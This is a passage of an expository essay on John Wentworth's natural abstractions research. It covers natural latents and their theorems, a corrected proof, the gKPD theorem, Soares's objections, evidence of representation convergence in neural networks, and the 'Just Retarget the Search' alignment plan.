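Wentworth had at least one finite result by then, which he described to Chan, Lang and Jenner before he published it. It concerns n variables and a target quantity. We remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. The total loss can't exceed the target's entropy, so at least one removal must lose no more than that entropy divided by n. With 1,000 variables and a target of 10 bits, at least one removal loses 0.01 bits or less. Just before that removal,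 no single remaining variable holds much information about the target that the others lack. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* describes the hope that interesting abstractions can be found there, but the result doesn't guarantee this. If one variable holds all the information about the target, it is removed first, and the next removal loses nothing because no information about the target remains.

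### Natural latents

Wentworth found that adding error terms directly to the old arguments gave weak results. With David Lorell he developed a definition that needs only two observed parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The two parts are independent of each other given the latent. The bias of a die does this for two batches of rolls.
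- **Redundancy.** An observer can work out the latent from either part alone. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example, because any small patch of the bicycle gives it away.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

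The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. A mediator is a variable Λ that makes the two parts independent once its value is fixed, and a quantity R is redundant if an observer can read it off either part. If R could still vary with Λ fixed, both parts would have to vary with it and would no longer be independent, so Λ must determine R. Since a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, every other mediator contains at least as much information as it does, and two natural latents for the same parts must determine each other.

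Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the two parts but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, and she has it if and only if her latent is natural. If her latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the central theorem. For the converse, suppose Bob uses the first part of the world as his latent. This is a mediator, because someone who already knows the first part learns nothing new about the second by looking at the first again. Bob could also use the second part. For the guarantee to hold, each part must therefore determine Alice's latent by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

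Both results survive small errors. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits of mutual information that remain between the two parts once an observer knows the mediator. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about R that remains after the observer sees only one part. The uncertainty about R given the mediator, H(R | Λ), then has a simple limit:

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on a coin whose bias, as in the illustration above, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem guarantees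 that the bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful count of the errors halves that to 0.058. The median is not a natural latent, because a coin that mostly lands heads might do so 60% or 90% of the time, and each batch therefore still gives information about the other after Carol knows which side came up more often. The example tests the central theorem but not the guarantee about translation.

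The bounds get worse as the number of observed parts grows. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate parts gives a poor guarantee, but grouping them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one. Similarly, when applying the theory to windows, it would be better to compare two large groups of windows than to treat each window as a separate part.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems answer the part of Soares's objection that he called fatal, because they hold for finite systems and a small error in the conditions causes only a small error in the conclusion. An earlier forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes good handling of approximation as a major missing piece. However, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the resampling theorem, which Soares had wanted to see repaired. Their theorems also don't establish that windows have a natural latent.

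### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had previously worked with a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. It requires only that an observer who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other, even if the observer can't work out the latent from one part. A reader gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn little more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The strict version of this latent would be coarser, such as whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Wentworth agreed, provided that the mirror and the skin respond to roughly the same temperatures.

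The strict definition gives much cleaner theorems, but it might have excluded cases that the looser one covers. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that it doesn't. In August, after spending most of four months on the problem, they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They argued that wherever a loose (stochastic) natural latent exists, a strict (deterministic) one also exists, with errors of comparable size.

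In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one step wrongly assumed that redrawing a latent from just one of the observed parts would approximately preserve its redundancy. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, acknowledged the mistake and proved a similar result with a different measure of error. Under the new measure, the redrawn latent meets one redundancy condition exactly, and each of its other errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell was not sure whether he and Wentworth should adopt the new measure in the rest of their work.

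Gillen and Harwood still believed the original claim. In January 2026 they reported that the best strict latent they could find never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best loose one. They searched only variables with two or three possible values, so the result was encouraging but far from a proof. Wentworth and Lorell posted a new proof on 11 August 2026.

The mistake did not affect the central theorem or the translation guarantee, because neither uses the failed step. It did remove a justification that Wentworth and Lorell had given for the paper. They had introduced the strict definition in *Natural Latents* as a way to get cleaner results "without sacrificing generality", and for about ten months they had no valid proof that it preserved generality. The forum version of *Natural Latents* includes a correction.

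## When short summaries exist, and whether different minds share them

Even if a repaired resampling theorem showed that some information about windows is repeated all over the world, Soares couldn't see how that would explain the short, usable concepts that he and Wentworth both cared about. When he asked, Wentworth pointed him to another result, the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem (gKPD).

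### What gKPD assumes

The classical theorem, from the 1930s, is about estimating the unknown parameters of a distribution from repeated observations. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the observations that loses no information about those parameters. For most distributions, the summary has to grow with the number of observations. If a summary of fixed length is sufficient for samples of any size, then under mild conditions the distribution must belong to the exponential family, a class of distributions that share a particular mathematical form.

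Wentworth's version allows the observations to follow different distributions. Θ is whatever makes the observations X₁, …, Xₙ independent of each other once an observer knows it, as the coin's identity did for the flips. G is a summary, much smaller than the data, that keeps everything the data reveal about Θ. If such a G exists, then all but a few of the observations fit this form:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Θ) ∝ h₁(X₁) × … × hₙ(Xₙ) × exp( u(Θ) · [g₁(X₁) + … + gₙ(Xₙ)] )

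Each function gᵢ turns one observation into a short list of numbers, and u(Θ) sets the weight of each number. The factors hᵢ don't involve Θ, so an observer can add up the lists and keep only the totals. The Boltzmann distribution has this form, with energy as the only number needed from each state. It makes the probability of a state x proportional to exp(−e(x)/kT), where e(x) is the state's energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant.

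Two textbook distributions, which are not in the chat log, show how much depends on G. If adult heights follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares are all anyone needs from a sample of known size, whether it has a thousand people or a million.

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. Suppose an observer knows its width but not its centre, θ. The probability density of an observation x is then 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)). The densities of n observations multiply to give a constant divided by a polynomial in θ of degree 2n, and two samples produce the same polynomial only if they contain the same values. To lose nothing about θ, the observer has to keep all n numbers. Here Θ is a single number, yet no short G exists. (The failure matters less with large samples, where an estimate of the centre and a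 measure of its precision keep nearly all the information.)

In his chat with Wentworth, Soares took it as obvious that short summaries exist all the time, and he wanted to know why. In the usual physics picture, someone observes a small fragment of a large system, and a function G estimates the system's energy from that fragment. In the gear example, G turns a patch of metal into an angular momentum, and in a survey of heights it gives the mean and the variance. Soares accepted that the exponential form follows easily once someone has found G, but he considered the existence of G the "magic step".

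For windows, he split this into two problems. The smaller was to explain when only a little information survives from one window to another, and the larger was to explain when an observer can summarise, with little effort, what one window reveals about that surviving information. He also noticed that Θ makes far-apart things independent, while much of what a person sees is close together, but he set that aside by assuming the data came in well-separated chunks.

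Wentworth replied that, on his reading of gKPD, the larger problem reduced to Θ being small. Soares disagreed because "the heavy lifting" in the theorem came from G existing. Wentworth realised he had not been distinguishing the two, and agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". Soares thought that assuming G was close to assuming the conclusion. The Cauchy distribution supports his view, at least for exact summaries.

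Earlier in the argument, Wentworth had also assumed without proof that exact constraints carry little information, so he had not shown even that Θ is small. One of his later examples shows how large the shared information can be. Trees of one species are roughly independent of each other given the species' typical genome, and any moderate sample of the trees is enough to reconstruct that genome, so it is a natural latent. But a pine's genome can exceed 20 billion letters. Biologists inferred that something like a genome must exist long before they could read one, so a person can have the concept while knowing hardly any of its content.

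### When natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell state plainly that a natural latent does not always exist, even approximately. For a latent Λ and two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, the redundancy condition amounts to an equation:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

This is a deterministic constraint, like those in the Telephone Theorem. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the two parts are independent given the value of some such constraint.

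The condition is hard to meet. With the coin flip and the paper record that is wrong 10% of the time, every combination of flip and record is possible. The only quantity that can be determined with certainty from either one alone is therefore a constant, which explains none of the information they share. Approximation doesn't help much. If Λ is the result of the flip, mediation holds exactly, but seeing only the paper leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If Λ is a constant, redundancy holds exactly, but the flip and the paper share 0.53 bits that Λ doesn't explain. Both errors are large, because a flip contains only one bit of information.

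Where a natural latent exists, it closes the gap that Soares found between Θ and G. Each part of the world determines Λ by itself, so the rule for computing Λ from that part is a summary, and its output is no longer than Λ. A short Λ therefore guarantees a short summary. But the definition requires this redundancy, so Soares's question becomes when the world is redundant in this way. That is an improvement on gKPD, because someone with a probability model of two parts of the world can check the condition.

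Wentworth and Lorell give an informal answer for systems that change over time. Suppose that over some period one component of a system's state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest becomes so mixed that its starting state doesn't help predict its final state. The unchanged component should then be an approximate natural latent between the system's first and last states. This is close to Soares's starting point, the energy of a gas, but it needs only a finite time and tolerates small errors.

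It is less clear what the condition would identify for a window. The natural latent between a window today and the same window next year would have to include its width and tint, but also each lasting scratch and the composition of the glass. The natural latent between that window and others on the street would leave out the scratches and might include the local style of frame. Both latents satisfy the definition for different pairs of parts, and neither is quite what people mean by "window".

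### Which abstractions a mind uses

Soares expected something like this. He guessed that once the notion was loose enough to cover windows, there would be "lots and lots" of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would heavily influence which ones it paid attention to. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes that its two agents, Alice and Bob, already agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to predict about them. Bob could satisfy the theorem and still never pay attention to the parts that interest Alice.

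Wentworth has argued that the physical world limits how we can sensibly divide it into parts. Things interact with their neighbours, he reasons, so it makes no sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One of his three critics was tentatively sceptical, because physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from all the particles.

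He claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, not that every mind uses all of them. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, for example, would have no concept of snow. Discreteness means that no abstraction is arbitrarily close to another, so a person who points approximately at one has picked it out. If he is right, having a great many abstractions is less of a problem, because an engineer who finds roughly the right concept in a machine has found the right one. The theorems don't establish discreteness, though. They require two natural latents over the same parts to match, but they set no minimum distance between latents over slightly different parts.

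In a later published conversation, another researcher raised a version of Soares's worry with Wentworth, asking why pressure, a useful concept to someone who cares about gases in bulk, would be useful to a mind that cares only about the position of one particle. Wentworth answered that if such a mind had to predict the particle's position well in advance, it would still do best with pressure, volume and temperature, for the same reason as in Soares's gas example. The mind can't choose which facts to track, because its observations determine what it can distinguish.

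That answer relies on the observer's instruments, and Wentworth agreed that a creature with different senses might need different summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural* takes a slightly different approach to a similar question. One reader of the conversation objected that the world constrains which concepts are worth having. You could define the centre of America as the point with half the population on each side, but nobody would get much use from it. The researcher replied that a summary is useful only for predicting particular things, and that someone can always construct just as many things it fails to predict. This is a more general form of the circularity that troubled Soares about windows.

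Wentworth's better argument concerned minds that don't know in advance what they will need. He compared this to a game in which players learn the winning conditions only late in the game. Until then, it helps to gather resources, learn many concepts and stay able to learn more. He thought that humans have this kind of general intelligence and that any AI that was both dangerous and highly useful would have it too. Even if the AI came to care about some arrangement of molecules, he argued, people could understand the concept once they focused on it. The AI would probably already track the most widely relevant abstractions, including general facts about humans. Soares found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments.

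This is weaker than the original convergence claim, since it only requires that capable minds can learn each other's abstractions. I might understand every concept in a foreign engineer's notebook once someone explained it and still not know which concept a given symbol stood for. People who examine a neural network face the same problem, and Soares's point about architecture and training still applies to it.

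### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence already shows a high degree of convergence. Researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks. They can also merge separately trained networks, or graft part of one onto another, and the result works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that networks trained on different kinds of data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

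Huh and colleagues tested this by giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But the overlap reached only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and they left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

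The rise in overlap with capability is evidence against the strongest form of Soares's guess, since models trained on pictures and models trained on text differ a good deal. It is weaker evidence for concepts shared by all minds, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. One critic argues that the networks are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world rather than on reality itself. The overlap score also measures which items a network treats as similar, and two networks could match on that while dividing the items into different concepts.

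Wentworth's own experiments were small. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that he had run no major test nearly two years after announcing the project. He replied that he had made some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when he could learn something from them, and was not trying to produce an impressive, defensible proof. When he later applied for a grant, the evaluator wrote in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that he wanted money for more research on natural abstractions and perhaps for products that would test his hypotheses.

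### From shared concepts to human values

Soares's doubt about human values mattered because he understood Wentworth's plan to include an account of them. One reason for the doubt is that values differ widely across cultures, even though people who share a culture can often infer each other's values. A participant in an earlier discussion called this the main kind of argument against human values being a natural abstraction.

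By August 2022 Wentworth had a plan that didn't depend on human values being a natural abstraction. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumed that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that a trained AI develops a general-purpose search process, a part that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Engineers would find this process and the AI's internal concept for a suitable goal, then connect the two. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". The goal could be human values, what the user intends, or imitation of a human. Wentworth guessed that the last two would be easier to express in the AI's internal language than human values.

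This somewhat weakens Soares's objection, since a plan that aims at the user's intentions doesn't need a theory of value. It still needs the AI's concept of intention to match the human one. Wentworth acknowledged that if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, could easily fail too, and the plan with it.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth keeps the same basic strategy and describes abstraction as a bottleneck for several quite different approaches to alignment. For instance, to write a program that finds bacteria in a physics simulation, someone would have to define "a thing that makes copies of itself". The copies are never identical atom for atom, so most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a copy.

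Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers go wrong when they decide in advance which parts of a network represent concepts. They might pick single neurons, or particular directions in the network's internal activity, and then find that each one seems to represent several unrelated things. He takes this as a sign that they have chosen the wrong units. Many people conclude instead that the world is too complicated for clean concepts, and Wentworth uses Soares's passage about the gas as one argument against them. But Soares had offered the gas as a simple case, and his doubts began with the step from the gas to windows.

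Wentworth also explains how closely the concepts would have to match. Suppose a stated goal is within a small error ε of what people want in every possible situation. An AI that pursues it perfectly will end up within 2ε of the best outcome, because the goal's score can be at most ε too high for the chosen outcome and at most ε too low for the best one. An approximate concept is therefore good enough if it is approximately right everywhere. A concept that is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong elsewhere causes trouble, as when Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails and got huge quantities of useless tacks.

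That standard is hard to test for, because two minds can agree on every familiar case of "what the user wants" and still disagree on cases that neither has encountered. Wentworth did not consider retargeting robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He wrote that it would be "game over" if engineers aimed one at a target that was not quite right.
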